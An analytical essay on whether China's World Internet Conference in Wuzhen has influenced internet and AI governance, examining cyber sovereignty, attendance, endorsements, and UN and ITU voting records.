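# How Far the World Internet Conference Has Influenced Internet and AI Governance

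## What the World Internet Conference is and what would count as influence

The World Internet Conference (WIC) is a yearly summit on internet technology and policy in Wuzhen, a town in the eastern Chinese province of Zhejiang. Since July 2022 the name has also covered the Beijing-based membership organisation that runs the summit. The first meeting took place in November 2014, and China's leaders have used the event ever since to put forward their view of how the world should govern the internet. More recently the organisation has taken up artificial intelligence (AI), for which it has a dedicated committee. It is harder to tell whether any of this has changed what other governments do, since a conference can be large, regular and well reported without changing any rules.

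The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and the Zhejiang provincial government jointly host the summit. The CAC polices what Chinese users may see online and answers to the Central Committee of the Communist Party. It grew out of the party's office for external propaganda, according to *China's vision to shape global internet governance*, a summary of research by the Australian think tank ASPI. Attendance is by invitation, so the guest list at Wuzhen reflects the hosts' choices as well as the guests' interest. Yang (2024), in *World Internet Conference and China's Promotion of Cyber Sovereignty*, contrasts this invitation-only format with the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, which is open to participants from around the world.

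### From summit to organisation

Six bodies founded the organisation on 12 July 2022. Five are Chinese: CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, which belongs to the CAC; the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages the .cn domain; the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent; and Zhijiang Lab, a research institute. The sixth is the GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile network operators.

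The World Internet Conference describes itself as an international organisation, but its members are institutions, companies, associations and individuals rather than states. It has counted 190 members from around 40 countries. A General Assembly of members, formally the highest authority, meets once every five years. A Council runs the organisation between meetings, and a Secretariat does the daily work. The regulator was to keep its leading role, with the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, as director-general, as Li reported in *China's World Internet Conference goes 'international'*, a South China Morning Post article on the launch.

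Members get roughly what a trade association offers. On a membership page, the World Internet Conference (2022) promised access to events, reports and statistics, places in training sessions, publicity through its media channels and the right to use the title of member. China Daily (2024) describes a non-profit member that has trained more than 100 young researchers and whose projects include a scholarship scheme for the Ghana Internet Governance School. Such work may well be useful to the people who take part, but it creates no obligation for Ghana.

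Unlike a treaty body, the WIC cannot bind states. Governments can take on duties towards one another through an intergovernmental organisation such as the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 states signed in July 2026. Alibaba cannot commit China by joining the WIC, and the GSMA cannot commit the countries where its operators do business. Any influence the WIC has must therefore come through persuasion, and the evidence for it must come from what governments and other bodies go on to do.

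### Cyber sovereignty and the two models

The idea most closely tied to the conference is cyber sovereignty (also called internet sovereignty), the principle that each state may choose how to run and regulate the internet on its own territory without outside interference. President Xi Jinping gave the standard statement of it when he opened the second summit on 16 December 2015. *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2015) sets out "four principles": respect for cyber sovereignty, peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. Xi derived cyber sovereignty from the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter. He said countries should be free to choose their own path of internet development, model of regulation and public policies, and should take part in international internet governance "on an equal footing". He also said no country should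 seek "cyber hegemony" or interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

Xi's "five proposals" in the same speech are more practical. He called on countries to build internet infrastructure faster, use the internet for cultural exchange, develop the digital economy, cooperate on security, and create a fairer system of governance. Combining these aims makes support harder to measure, because a minister who wants fibre-optic cable and investment can endorse the whole list without holding any view about censorship.

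Even the meaning of "sovereignty" is disputed. *China's Internet Conference* (2015), a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, notes that the US government accepts that sovereignty applies online but takes a narrower view of how far it permits control of content. McKune and Ahmed (2018), in *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China's Internet Sovereignty Agenda*, argue that the Chinese version means a regime's absolute control over its population's digital experience. A government that affirms sovereignty in cyberspace may mean either of these, or something in between.

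The idea of cyber sovereignty is also older than the conference. McKune and Ahmed find its core tenets in Chinese academic and policy circles as early as the 1990s. A 2010 government white paper stated that the internet within China's borders is under Chinese sovereignty, and China's delegation presented the principle at an international conference in Budapest in 2012. The conference in Wuzhen has elaborated the idea. Yang traces this through *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, a series of papers that three Chinese research institutions have presented there since 2019. The first edition defined cyber sovereignty as an extension of national sovereignty, the 2020 edition added obligations such as not infringing on other countries' interests, and a later one argued that cyber sovereignty is an independent rule of international law. Yang sees this as an effort to turn a political slogan into a legal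 principle.

A dispute over who should make the rules underlies the one over sovereignty. In the multistakeholder model, governments, companies, engineers and civil society share the work. Examples are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers and companies develop technical standards, and ICANN, which coordinates domain names. In the multilateral model, states decide, usually through the United Nations. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, note that China has for this reason favoured the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, over the IETF for setting internet standards. They also report that in 2015 Lu Wei, then head of the CAC, described one approach as letting all stakeholders make rules as equals and the other as having the state set the rules on the basis of cyber sovereignty.

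Official Chinese language is often softer than Lu's. Xi called for "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation" that would include companies, technical communities, non-governmental institutions and citizens. Some participants saw this wording as a step towards the multistakeholder model. McKune and Ahmed are sceptical, because civil society organisations had no such role in any of the four summits they studied. The vocabulary of the official press supports their scepticism. In 906 *China Daily* reports from 2014 to 2023 that mention the conference, Yang counted 179 uses of "sovereignty", 16 of "multilateralism" and none of "multistakeholder".

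### How to judge influence

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or other actors should behave. In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms spread in three stages, which they called the life cycle of a norm. In the first stage, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" use an organisational platform to try to persuade states to accept a new standard. If enough states accept it, the norm passes a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which other states adopt it quickly, partly to belong and to look legitimate. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink found that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that adoption by some states matters more than adoption by others. Their example of a fast cascade is the ban on anti-personnel landmines,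 which about 60 states supported in May 1997 and about twice as many supported by December.

Many norms never get that far. In 2018, McKune and Ahmed placed internet sovereignty in the emergence stage because governments and scholars discussed it widely but still questioned its legitimacy. In this model, China is the norm entrepreneur and the WIC is one of its platforms.

The life cycle describes norms rather than conferences, so applying it to the WIC requires some adaptation. The four tests below are a working scale for doing this, ordered from weak evidence to strong. Finnemore and Sikkink did not propose these tests.

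1. Attendance. Governments, companies and experts come to Wuzhen or join the organisation. This shows that the conference can gather an audience, which any norm entrepreneur needs. It shows little else, and rank tells more than numbers do: in 2015, CFR noted, the United States and other Western governments sent representatives from their embassies in Beijing.

2. Endorsement. A participant signs a text or speaks publicly for its principles. A government's signature weighs more than a company's, and a statement that the organisers issue on behalf of "participants" weighs very little until somebody can say who agreed to it.

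3. Reuse. The conference's language turns up in texts that other bodies negotiate, such as a UN resolution, a regional agreement or a technical standard. Yang treats this kind of institutionalisation as a condition for reaching the cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink were less strict, since votes for women spread widely before most international organisations had any rule on the subject, but they too thought it the usual route.

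4. Changed behaviour. States pass laws, cast votes or alter their practice in line with the norm, and would have acted otherwise before. Only at this level could anyone say that the conference had helped to change how the internet works for the people who use it.

Each test also requires asking whether the result would have happened without the conference. Even attendance may not be due to the conference itself. Most of the heads of government who spoke at the 2015 opening came from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security bloc led by China and Russia, and CFR observed that the bloc was meeting in China that same week, so they had another reason to be in the country.

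An endorsement may reflect a view the speaker already held. Russia's prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, used his 2015 speech in Wuzhen to call for a larger role for the ITU, but Russia had been pressing for more state control of internet governance for years, so the speech shows agreement and is hardly evidence that the conference persuaded anyone. Reused language is hard to trace to its source. "Sovereign equality" comes from the UN Charter, so its reappearance in a resolution would not show that the conference had any influence. "Community with a shared future in cyberspace" is much more distinctive, but it is a version of a slogan used throughout Xi's foreign policy, and a diplomat could have picked it up in many places other than Wuzhen.

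The order of events is a good first check for influence on behaviour. Data localisation laws, which make companies store users' data inside the country, fit cyber sovereignty very well. But in McKune and Ahmed's chronology, Russia's rules date from September 2015, three months before Xi's speech, so the speech cannot have prompted them. They also came well before China's own Cybersecurity Law of June 2017.

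In a convincing case of influence, a government would take a position after Wuzhen that it had not held before, in wording that first appeared there, and some record would show how the government came to adopt that wording. This standard is demanding, and it may miss slow influence. Chen and Gao describe socialisation as one way that norms spread. People meet repeatedly in the same setting, exchange views, and gradually change their sense of what is legitimate. That process leaves few documents behind, so a lack of traceable cases is weak evidence against slow influence. It is a stronger reason to doubt specific claims that the conference brought about a particular vote or law.

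### Three common errors

Attending the conference does not imply supporting it. More than 2,000 representatives from over 120 countries and regions attended the 2015 summit, according to DigiChina's translation of the *Wuzhen Initiative*, a statement from the summit. One speaker, Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales, told the audience that the idea of a government controlling what people in its territory know would become antiquated. According to McKune and Ahmed, the conference's official website replaced his remark in its Chinese version with one about better machine translation and governments analysing people's communications.

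It would also be a mistake to credit the conference with all of China's influence. LSE's *China as an emerging norm entrepreneur in cyber governance* (2024) recounts that China, Russia and other SCO members sent the UN a draft code of conduct based on state sovereignty in 2011, three years before the first conference in Wuzhen, and that most Western states rejected it. Its sponsors submitted a revised version in 2015. Chatham House describes continued lobbying for cyber sovereignty at the UN and in other forums. These channels, or loans, trade and ordinary diplomacy, could have contributed to any shift in other governments' positions, including the 2018 UN vote that Yang links to the conference.

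The last error is to rely only on the organisers or only on their opponents. A ten-year review on the World Internet Conference's website says Xi's vision grew "from a Chinese initiative to an international consensus", and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Xi Jinping Delivers a Video Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2023), reported "widespread international recognition". When the organisation was founded, David Bandurski of China Media Project proposed a "WIC Hall of Shame" for those who joined, in *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task* (2022). He expected the CAC to run the secretariat from within and foreign members to serve as tokens. That may be a fair warning about who controls the body, but it does not show whether the conference affects other governments. Academic work does not always fill this gap. Yang, who studied a decade of the conference's documents and press coverage,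 writes that her research covers China's methods of promotion but not their effectiveness.

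## Who attends, who signs and how analysts have judged it

The organisers sought an endorsement at the first conference, in November 2014, but failed to get it. On the second night, guests in Wuzhen found a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under their hotel room doors. Chang (2014), reporting for Singapore's *Straits Times*, put the delivery at 11 p.m., while DigiChina's *China's World Internet Conference Struggles to Live Up to Its Name* (2018) puts it at around midnight. Guests had to send in any changes by 8 a.m. Many attendees had already checked out, according to Silicon Republic's *China slides internet declaration under conference attendees hotel room doors*.

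The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014) lists all nine points of the draft. Most would have been uncontroversial, such as more bandwidth for developing countries, protection for children online and faster customs clearance for e-commerce. But the second point called for respect for the "Internet sovereignty of all countries", and the preamble for a governance system based on "multilateralism, democracy and transparency". The organisers had also written the text in their guests' name, opening with what "participants in the Conference acknowledge".

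One guest's reply survives because Mueller (2014) forwarded it to a public mailing list in *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit*. Izumi Aizu, a civil society participant from Tama University in Tokyo, thanked the organisers for a "wonderful event" but wrote that nobody could meet such a deadline and that setting it went against the conference's own slogan of an internet "shared and governed by all". He also objected that the draft did not mention the multistakeholder approach, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the Tunis Agenda, the 2005 UN text that led to the IGF. He sent his email just before 10 a.m. local time, two hours late. The same morning James Seng, another attendee, presented a separate statement on behalf of members of the internet community, which he also published on CircleID as *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit* (2014). Conference staff accepted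 it, and others told Seng that Lu Wei had read it.

The organisers then dropped the declaration. Chang reported that Chinese media called the conference a "watershed" and Western media called it a fiasco. The episode is weaker evidence about cyber sovereignty than people sometimes assume, because Aizu's first complaint was about procedure, and he might have refused even a text he agreed with if it had been presented the same way. It shows that the hosts either misjudged their guests or did not think the guests' consent mattered much.

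### What governments have put their names to

A year later the organisers issued a "Wuzhen Initiative". Its opening lines, in DigiChina's translation, closely follow the failed draft, including the phrases "global village" and "community of common destiny". In 2016 there was another statement, which the organisers' advisory committee was this time supposed to approve. Internet Governance Project's *A Second Look at the Wuzhen Summit* (2016), a commentary from the US research group to which Mueller belongs, cites an attendee who said the committee asked the organisers to let the whole summit discuss and approve the text. That never happened, so the statement is weak evidence of endorsement.

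The 2017 summit produced a more substantial result, a "'Belt and Road' Digital Economy International Cooperation Initiative", named after China's programme of infrastructure building abroad. DigiChina lists seven states that endorsed it: Egypt, Laos, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. This list is slightly uncertain because other accounts differ. Belt and Road Portal's *Initiative on Belt and Road digital economy cooperation launched*, an official Chinese account, counts only six countries besides China. Rəhimova's *IV World Internet Conference gives idea to create Digital Silk Road* names six, without Egypt. 亿邦动力研究院's *多国共同发起“一带一路”数字经济合作倡议* (2017), a fuller report by the Chinese e-commerce research firm Ebrun, includes Egypt among the sponsors but names neither Egypt nor Turkey among the delegations at the launch.

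DigiChina called the document vague, and the full text supports that description. The governments made their 15 proposals "on a voluntary and non-binding basis", and most of the proposals begin with a verb such as "encourage" or "promote". The text includes no sums of money or deadlines. Point 14, which concerns internet governance, affirms the need to "fully respect sovereignty in cyberspace" and favours a "multilateral, democratic and transparent" system. But it also supports policies that "preserve the global nature of the Internet", so a government could sign without choosing between the two models.

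These endorsements also probably resulted mainly from bilateral diplomacy rather than from the conference, which was a convenient place to announce them. Ebrun notes that China's planning agency had already signed memoranda on digital cooperation with 14 countries, including six of the seven endorsing states (all but Thailand). The other eight, among them South Korea, Poland and Estonia, are on none of the lists for the Wuzhen text.

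China moved the follow-up, in October 2023, to its own Belt and Road Forum. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists 13 partners alongside China, of which only Laos and Thailand had backed the 2017 text. The *Beijing Initiative on the Belt and Road International Digital Economy Cooperation*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opens with almost the same sentence as the 2017 text, so the wording has survived, though only in another text sponsored by China.

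### Who comes, and why

Governments with closer relations with China have tended to send higher-ranking visitors. DigiChina wrote in 2018 that the United States used to send low-level officers from its missions in Beijing or Shanghai because US officials did not want to lend support to a Chinese alternative to the multistakeholder model. The European Commission sent teams of mid-level officials to document the event and report back. Russia and the Central Asian states sent high-level delegations.

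Western companies have been less consistent. Most sent country heads in 2015, and few top chief executives came in 2016, but in 2017 the heads of Apple, Google and Cisco spoke or sat on panels. DigiChina attributes this to companies weighing the fear of looking too close to the Chinese government against the fear of looking too distant. A year later the mood had changed again, and TechCentral's *China's grand Internet vision is starting to ring hollow* (2018) described a Chinese internet "more censored than ever". These swings suggest that chief executives come for the Chinese market and stay away when their prospects there look poor, so their presence is weak evidence that they support a theory of sovereignty.

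DigiChina describes an annual closed-door session at which a senior CAC official heard foreign companies' and governments' concerns about China's Cybersecurity Law and gave them some idea of the regulator's thinking. That session alone might justify the trip for a company that has to comply with the law.

Others have gone in the hope of changing the conference. Fadi Chehadé, then head of ICANN, agreed in 2015 to co-chair the advisory committee with Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. In a post reproduced by Domain Mondo, a blog on the domain name industry, he said he was acting in a personal capacity and wanted to "champion" the multistakeholder model. Observer Research Foundation's *China's internet diplomacy after the Wuzhen Summit* counted the 31-member committee as a major achievement, because it was meant to make the conference reflect all countries' concerns in a more balanced way. The committee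 also included the chairman of Russia's Safe Internet League and Fang Binxing, the architect of China's system for blocking foreign websites. Internet Governance Project's *Wuzhen Promotes the Chinese Internet Way* (2016) found no sign of wider debate in the programme of the first summit after the committee was created. It also used the term "useful innocents" for foreign scholars whom the Chinese press had quoted praising China's approach. One of them, David Kurt Herold, replied below the article that critics who refuse to engage with Chinese arguments leave the Communist Party free to do as it pleases.

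*China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, interviews guests with more practical interests. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an ITU group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, wanted to learn about Chinese AI companies in her field. Terry Sweetser, who chairs a routing security group at APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, praised China's infrastructure. A lecturer from the University of The Gambia talked about farming and medicine. A state newspaper chooses whom it quotes, so these guests are hardly a fair sample. Still, the newspaper quoted no praise for cyber sovereignty from any of the three, though it had good reason to print some.

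### The sceptics, 2015 to 2022

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) went to the second summit and wrote about it twice. In the first piece, for CFR, he warned that despite the money and political capital China had spent, the conference's reach might "remain limited to China's friends". In the second, *Final Thoughts on China's World Internet Conference*, he criticized the format. Panels had far too many people on them, speakers rarely responded to one another, and few panels left time for questions. For example, Zhao Houlin, the secretary-general of the ITU, said on a panel that states would dominate cybersecurity, that the ITU would serve as the place to solve real problems, and that he hoped to count on China's support. Nobody got the chance to ask him what he meant, though this was about as important a remark as anyone could make at such an event.

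Other visitors had the same complaint. In 2016 a Western attendee told the Internet Governance Project that panellists spoke for six minutes each, with no audience questions and no free time between sessions to talk. Two years later DigiChina wrote that the major questions of internet governance "get no serious discussion" in Wuzhen and that supporters of the two models have "minimal substantive interaction". It added that the conference may have lost its chance of real international engagement in 2014, when the papers were slipped under the doors. The slow socialisation that Chen and Gao describe depends on conversations that these visitors did not find.

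They may have been looking mainly at the large public sessions, but some exchange does take place in Wuzhen in small, invitation-only meetings. Segal heard of a freer, closed-door discussion on cybersecurity that turned away many people who wanted to join. A participant in a think tank roundtable at the 2018 summit wrote in Brookings' *Can China have difficult conversations about the internet?* that the discussion of US-China relations in cyberspace got stuck on the trade war. The discussion of AI went better because both sides were worried about ethics, discrimination and the future of work.

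In 2021 ASPI concluded that the conference had won little support from the West. The US State Department, which has an interest in the answer, helped fund the research, but the finding fits what DigiChina and Segal had reported about Western delegations.

After the conference became a permanent organisation in July 2022, Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, argued in Brookings' *Protecting the open internet from China's latest governance body* that in the short term it was unlikely to be recognised as a legitimate place for governance discussions or to displace the IGF. One of his reasons was that governance bodies grow out of particular historical and political circumstances and are hard to create on demand. He also pointed out that China still relied on the IETF, ICANN and the IGF to advance its agenda, and that the conference excluded civil society. He thought resistance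 to the Chinese model came from the Global South as well as the West. But he also wrote that the IGF had mostly failed to produce tangible policy results, which left China an opening.

David Bandurski, at China Media Project, agreed that the conference had promoted its agenda "poorly, to date", but he was more worried about the future. He expected the organisation to become a permanent base for the party's international campaigning on cyberspace. He and Komaitis differ mainly over what would count as a danger. Komaitis asked whether the WIC could replace existing institutions, and thought China was more likely to spread features of its model by exporting surveillance technology and telecoms networks. Bandurski was concerned about gradual pressure on the values behind internet governance, which a body could exert without replacing existing institutions.

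### The case that the conference was changing

Rogier Creemers, a China scholar who attended the 2014 summit, was less negative. In an online exchange with Bandurski and others, he wrote that China did not yet have adequate answers to many detailed questions about the future internet, but that its project was "rather attractive" to many who found the Western agenda of an open internet harmful or hypocritical. Many people held that view after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about US surveillance.

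The most ambitious claim came from Peixi Xu, a professor at the Communication University of China, in *From ICANN57 Hyderabad to the 3rd WIC Wuzhen Summit*, published by CircleID in December 2016. Xu thought it "only half true" that the summit promoted multilateralism and sovereignty. He argued that the 2014 meeting expressed anger about Snowden's revelations, the 2015 meeting used sovereignty for self-defence, and the 2016 meeting made a "multistakeholder turn" because its statement referred to "multi-party" participation. He conceded that this was "not real multistakeholder, of course", but saw it as a change in awareness. *Wuzhen Conference signals China internet policy shift*, a briefing from the same month, also detected a change under the CAC's new head and expected the regulator to keep a lower profile.

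Xu's article persuaded the Internet Governance Project to soften its "entirely negative" first view. The project had relied on a Chinese press report, and it found that the report's strongest sovereignty language came from the 2014 statement, which suggested that the official position had changed since. But it preferred to call the change "a slight bend in the road", because the liberal wording was in an English document that few Chinese people would read, while the nationalist wording was in a major Chinese-language newspaper.

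The language used before and after 2016 suggests a slight shift that year or, at most, a short-lived change of direction. "Multi-party participation" was not new in 2016, as Xi had used almost the same phrase in Wuzhen the year before. The 2017 initiative returned to "multilateral, democratic and transparent". China Daily's *WIC Wuzhen Summit* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Premier Li Qiang was still asking the summit to improve the "multilateral cyberspace governance system".

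### How the old verdicts look in 2026

Most of these judgements are now old. DigiChina does not appear to have reassessed the conference since 2018, or CFR since Segal's two pieces in 2015. Recent work on China's digital influence tends to focus on other subjects. DFRLab (2026), for instance, examined the Digital Silk Road, the digital side of the Belt and Road, including how countries become locked in to Chinese technology. The sceptics' judgements are therefore worth checking against what has happened since, though nearly all the numbers come from the organisers or Chinese state media.

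The numbers of members and countries represented have both roughly doubled since the launch in July 2022, when state media reported more than 100 members from nearly 20 countries. By June 2024 the organisation claimed nearly 140 from around 30, in China Daily's *Join the World Internet Conference membership to shape the digital future together* (2024). The World Internet Conference's latest figure, on a page written after the eleventh summit in late 2024, is 190 from around 40. This is respectable growth for a new body, but members include individuals as well as companies and institutes, so a single researcher can be enough to add a country.

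The organisation has also held events outside Wuzhen. Its first Asia-Pacific summit, held in Hong Kong in April 2025, drew just under 1,000 people from more than 50 countries and regions, according to China Daily (2025). The main summit had fewer guests in 2026 than in 2015 and only slightly more than in 2016, though they came from somewhat more places. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) gives about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions for November 2026. The 2015 summit had more than 2,000 from over 120. APNIC's *Event Wrap* (2016) gives more than 1,600 from over 110 economies for the 2016 summit.

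The rank of those attending is harder to judge. The newspaper also reports a meeting that drew ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries, or about one in seven of the countries and regions present, but does not name them. IBM and AMD received awards alongside Baidu, Tencent and Xiaomi, but a prize from the organisers does not commit the winner to anything. There is little evidence for assessing DigiChina's complaint about the lack of debate, because state media covered the speeches and prizes but did not report whether anyone argued.

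Segal's prediction has fared less well, at least in its strict form. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister, spoke at the opening, as did Premier Li and a UN under-secretary-general. Spain belongs to both the EU and NATO, and in 2015 Western governments had sent embassy staff. Díaz said that the summit "showcases a way of common governance", a public endorsement that the conference had found very hard to get from senior Western politicians in its early years. But the endorsement was vague, and her other quoted remarks called for open-source and inclusive AI that serves people's well-being, a position she could have taken at almost any technology conference in Europe.

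## Whether support in the Global South can be traced to the conference

Developing countries hold most of the votes at the UN, so their support would matter more than a friendly speech by a Spanish minister. Yang made the most direct attempt to connect that support with Wuzhen. She counted words in both *China Daily* and the conference's official documents, and listed the governments that had attended regularly.

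Yang argues that China chose its language to suit this audience, and that Xi's four principles were meant to recall the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence. China put those forward in the 1950s, when it was establishing relations with neighbours such as India and Burma. They included respect for sovereignty and non-interference, and Asian and African governments expanded them at the Bandung Conference in Indonesia in 1955. That conference was the starting point for the Non-Aligned Movement, which now has 120 member states. A minister from one of those states would find the language used at Wuzhen familiar, and might agree with much of it before attending.

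The word counts support her account of the pitch. "Development" appears 157 times in the official documents and "security" 68 times, while "sovereignty" is not among the 80 most common words, all of which appear at least 15 times. Because the conference offers so much on development, regular attendance is weak evidence of support for sovereignty.

Yang names 65 UN member states, plus Palestine, as regular participants. Most belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and most have joined the Belt and Road Initiative. Those that have joined the initiative include 23 of the world's least developed countries, mainly in Africa.

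### The vote on resolution 73/27

On 5 December 2018 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 73/27, which set up a working group on rules for how states behave in cyberspace and opened it to every member state. The vote was 119 to 46, with 14 abstentions. Yang writes that China's promotion of cyber sovereignty in Wuzhen is influencing global rule-making and calls the resolution a sign of this. Her evidence is that 52 of the 119 states in favour were frequent attendees of the conference. She did not, however, examine whether the promotion worked.

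If 52 of Yang's 65 regulars voted for the resolution, 80% of them supported it, compared with 52% of the other UN members (67 of 128). Matching Yang's published list against the UN General Assembly's record of the vote gives 55 yes votes from the regulars, which makes the gap slightly wider. It is unclear why the two counts differ.

Her list is incomplete. It ends with "etc.", and she assembled it from official websites and press reports because the organisers have never published complete lists of participants. She does not say how many times a government had to attend to count as a regular. The list also covers a decade of conferences, about half of them held after the vote, so some of these governments may have started attending only after it.

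A bigger problem is that the 128 "other" states include nearly all the Western ones, which mostly voted against the resolution and had largely not sent senior representatives to Wuzhen. One way to avoid this is to compare states within a single region. Africa is the most useful region because it has many regulars and many non-regulars.

| States compared | Regular attendees voting yes | Other states voting yes |
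|---|---|---|
| All UN members, using Yang's count | 52 of 65 (80%) | 67 of 128 (52%) |
| All UN members, matching her list to the record | 55 of 65 (85%) | 64 of 128 (50%) |
| African members | 20 of 22 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| African members present for the vote | 20 of 21 (95%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

No African state voted against the resolution, and the gap almost disappears among those that voted yes or abstained. Most of the difference in the third row comes from five states that did not attend regularly and did not vote at all. These are small numbers from one continent, and Yang may have missed some African visitors. Still, they suggest that the worldwide gap mainly reflects which countries are missing from Yang's list, and that an African government was about as likely to support the resolution whether or not it went regularly to Wuzhen.

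### What the resolution contained

Russia introduced the draft, which eventually had 34 sponsors, including China. Yang's list includes 24 of them. This is a closer link than the one she reports, because sponsoring a text takes more commitment than voting for it. But the 24 include Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Syria, which would very likely have supported the draft without the conference. Since the hosts choose whom to invite, a sympathetic government could easily appear on both lists without one causing the other.

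Many governments also had a simple reason to vote yes, since a working group open to all would give them a seat. *Cyber Sovereignty* (Hulvey, 2022) explains that the UN had until then worked out rules for cyberspace in small groups of experts, typically from 15 to 25 countries.

The support of 119 states is weak evidence that all of them had adopted cyber sovereignty in the Chinese sense, though it far exceeds the third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink place the usual tipping point for a norm. Most of the rules in the resolution, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (UN General Assembly, 2018), restate what the expert groups had already agreed by consensus in 2013 and 2015. The preamble does affirm that sovereignty applies to states' conduct online and to infrastructure on their territory, and that states have a right and duty to combat "false or distorted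 news" that could amount to interference, which comes close to Beijing's view. But under the same resolution, states should also respect freedom of expression online and preserve the free flow of information, so a government could support it for either set of reasons.

The First Committee, which prepares the Assembly's resolutions on security, had also voted on a rival US draft on 8 November. That vote is a better test of loyalty, because China opposed the draft. It passed by 139 to 11, with 18 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's report on the committee's work. Of Yang's 65 regulars, 38 voted for it and only six joined China in voting against it: Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Russia, Syria and Zimbabwe. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea, Malawi and Samoa, all regulars, sponsored both drafts. The regulars were less likely than other states to vote for the US text (58% did,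 compared with 79%), but most of them evidently did not think they were choosing between two models of the internet.

The next shift in support for the Russian text had little to do with Wuzhen. In 2018, the committee approved the text by 109 to 45, with 16 abstentions. A United Nations account of the following year's session records that the committee approved a successor text by 124 to 6, with 48 abstentions. By then the working group existed and the new text welcomed its launch, which is a more likely explanation for the fall in opposition than the states that had voted no suddenly embracing cyber sovereignty.

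The best evidence of reuse is a phrase in the preamble of UN resolution 73/27, which gives states the objective of "shaping a community of shared future for humankind in cyberspace". This is nearly word for word the conference's recurring theme. The title of the first summit, in 2014, included "Building a Cyberspace Community of Shared Destiny", and later summits used the "shared future" version. So 119 states voted for a resolution containing a distinctive Chinese phrase.

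That is a success for Chinese diplomacy, but it is hard to credit to the conference. The draft already contained the phrase when China and the other sponsors submitted it, so Chinese diplomats could have supplied the wording themselves. The phrase also creates no duties, because it is in the preamble.

### The same divide in 2012

Many developing countries had taken similar positions before the conference existed. In December 2012, members of the ITU met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty last negotiated in 1988. China wanted a larger role for the ITU in running the internet, and the United States opposed any such role. The ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* reports that 89 states signed the revised treaty on 14 December, almost two years before the first summit in Wuzhen. Hulvey counts 55 states against it.

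Hulvey sorted these states by how closely their UN voting records matched the United States'. In the group that matched least, which she calls "statist", 47 backed the treaty and two opposed it. In the middle group of "independent" states, which includes Ethiopia, Mozambique and Rwanda, 35 backed it and nine opposed it. In the "liberal" group, seven backed it and 42 opposed it. The sorting is rough, since her liberal group includes Russia. She also estimates that an otherwise average member of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had a 97% probability of supporting the treaty.

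The ITU's list of signatories includes at least 17 of the governments that later became Yang's regulars, among them Algeria, Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Anyone who traces the 2018 vote to the Wuzhen conference has to explain why these governments were already siding with China in 2012.

Hulvey does think China persuaded people in Dubai. When the United States proposed adding human rights to the preamble, China answered that states had rights too, including sovereignty and development. Iran and Cuba repeated the argument. The African Group then offered a compromise recognising every member state's right of access to international telecommunication services, and a version of it passed by 77 to 33. Her statistics cannot fully separate the appeal of China's argument from views that governments already held, and Russia and several Arab states were pressing for a stronger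 state role at the same meeting. But if she is right, China could win over a majority through ordinary diplomacy at the ITU, without a summit of its own.

The African delegates she quotes had their own reasons. Togo's delegate asked what purpose the regulations served if they did not recognise the rights of states. Botswana's argued that a state must have access to networks before its citizens can claim online education, commerce and health care from it. This argument is about public services and does not support censorship. Botswana signed the 2012 treaty but abstained on resolution 73/27, so support for states' rights in one negotiation did not guarantee support in a later one.

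A few governments seem to have moved, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the conference influenced them. LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012) lists Kenya and Costa Rica among the countries that warned in Dubai that they would be unable to sign. Both are on Yang's list of regulars, and both voted for the Russian text in 2018. That sequence is consistent with influence, but both also voted for the US draft, and signing a telecoms treaty is a different decision from voting for a working group. Statements made on the floor are also an imperfect guide, since Egypt gave the same warning and then signed. India, which is not among Yang's regulars, also stayed off the 2012 list and voted for both drafts six years later. Interviews with the Kenyan and Costa Rican officials who prepared the 2018 votes might show whether Wuzhen influenced them.

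### Other routes for the same ideas

China has several other ways to reach the same governments, some of which involve much closer cooperation than an annual summit. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is the clearest case. Besides sending the codes of conduct to the UN, its members adopted an agreement on information security in 2009. McKune and Ahmed describe how the SCO's anti-terrorism arm keeps shared databases that each member's police can search. In 2015 the SCO held an exercise in the Chinese city of Xiamen where officials practised finding extremist posts, identifying the people behind them and arresting them. Meiya Pico, a Chinese digital forensics company, says it has provided training in all six of the original member states.

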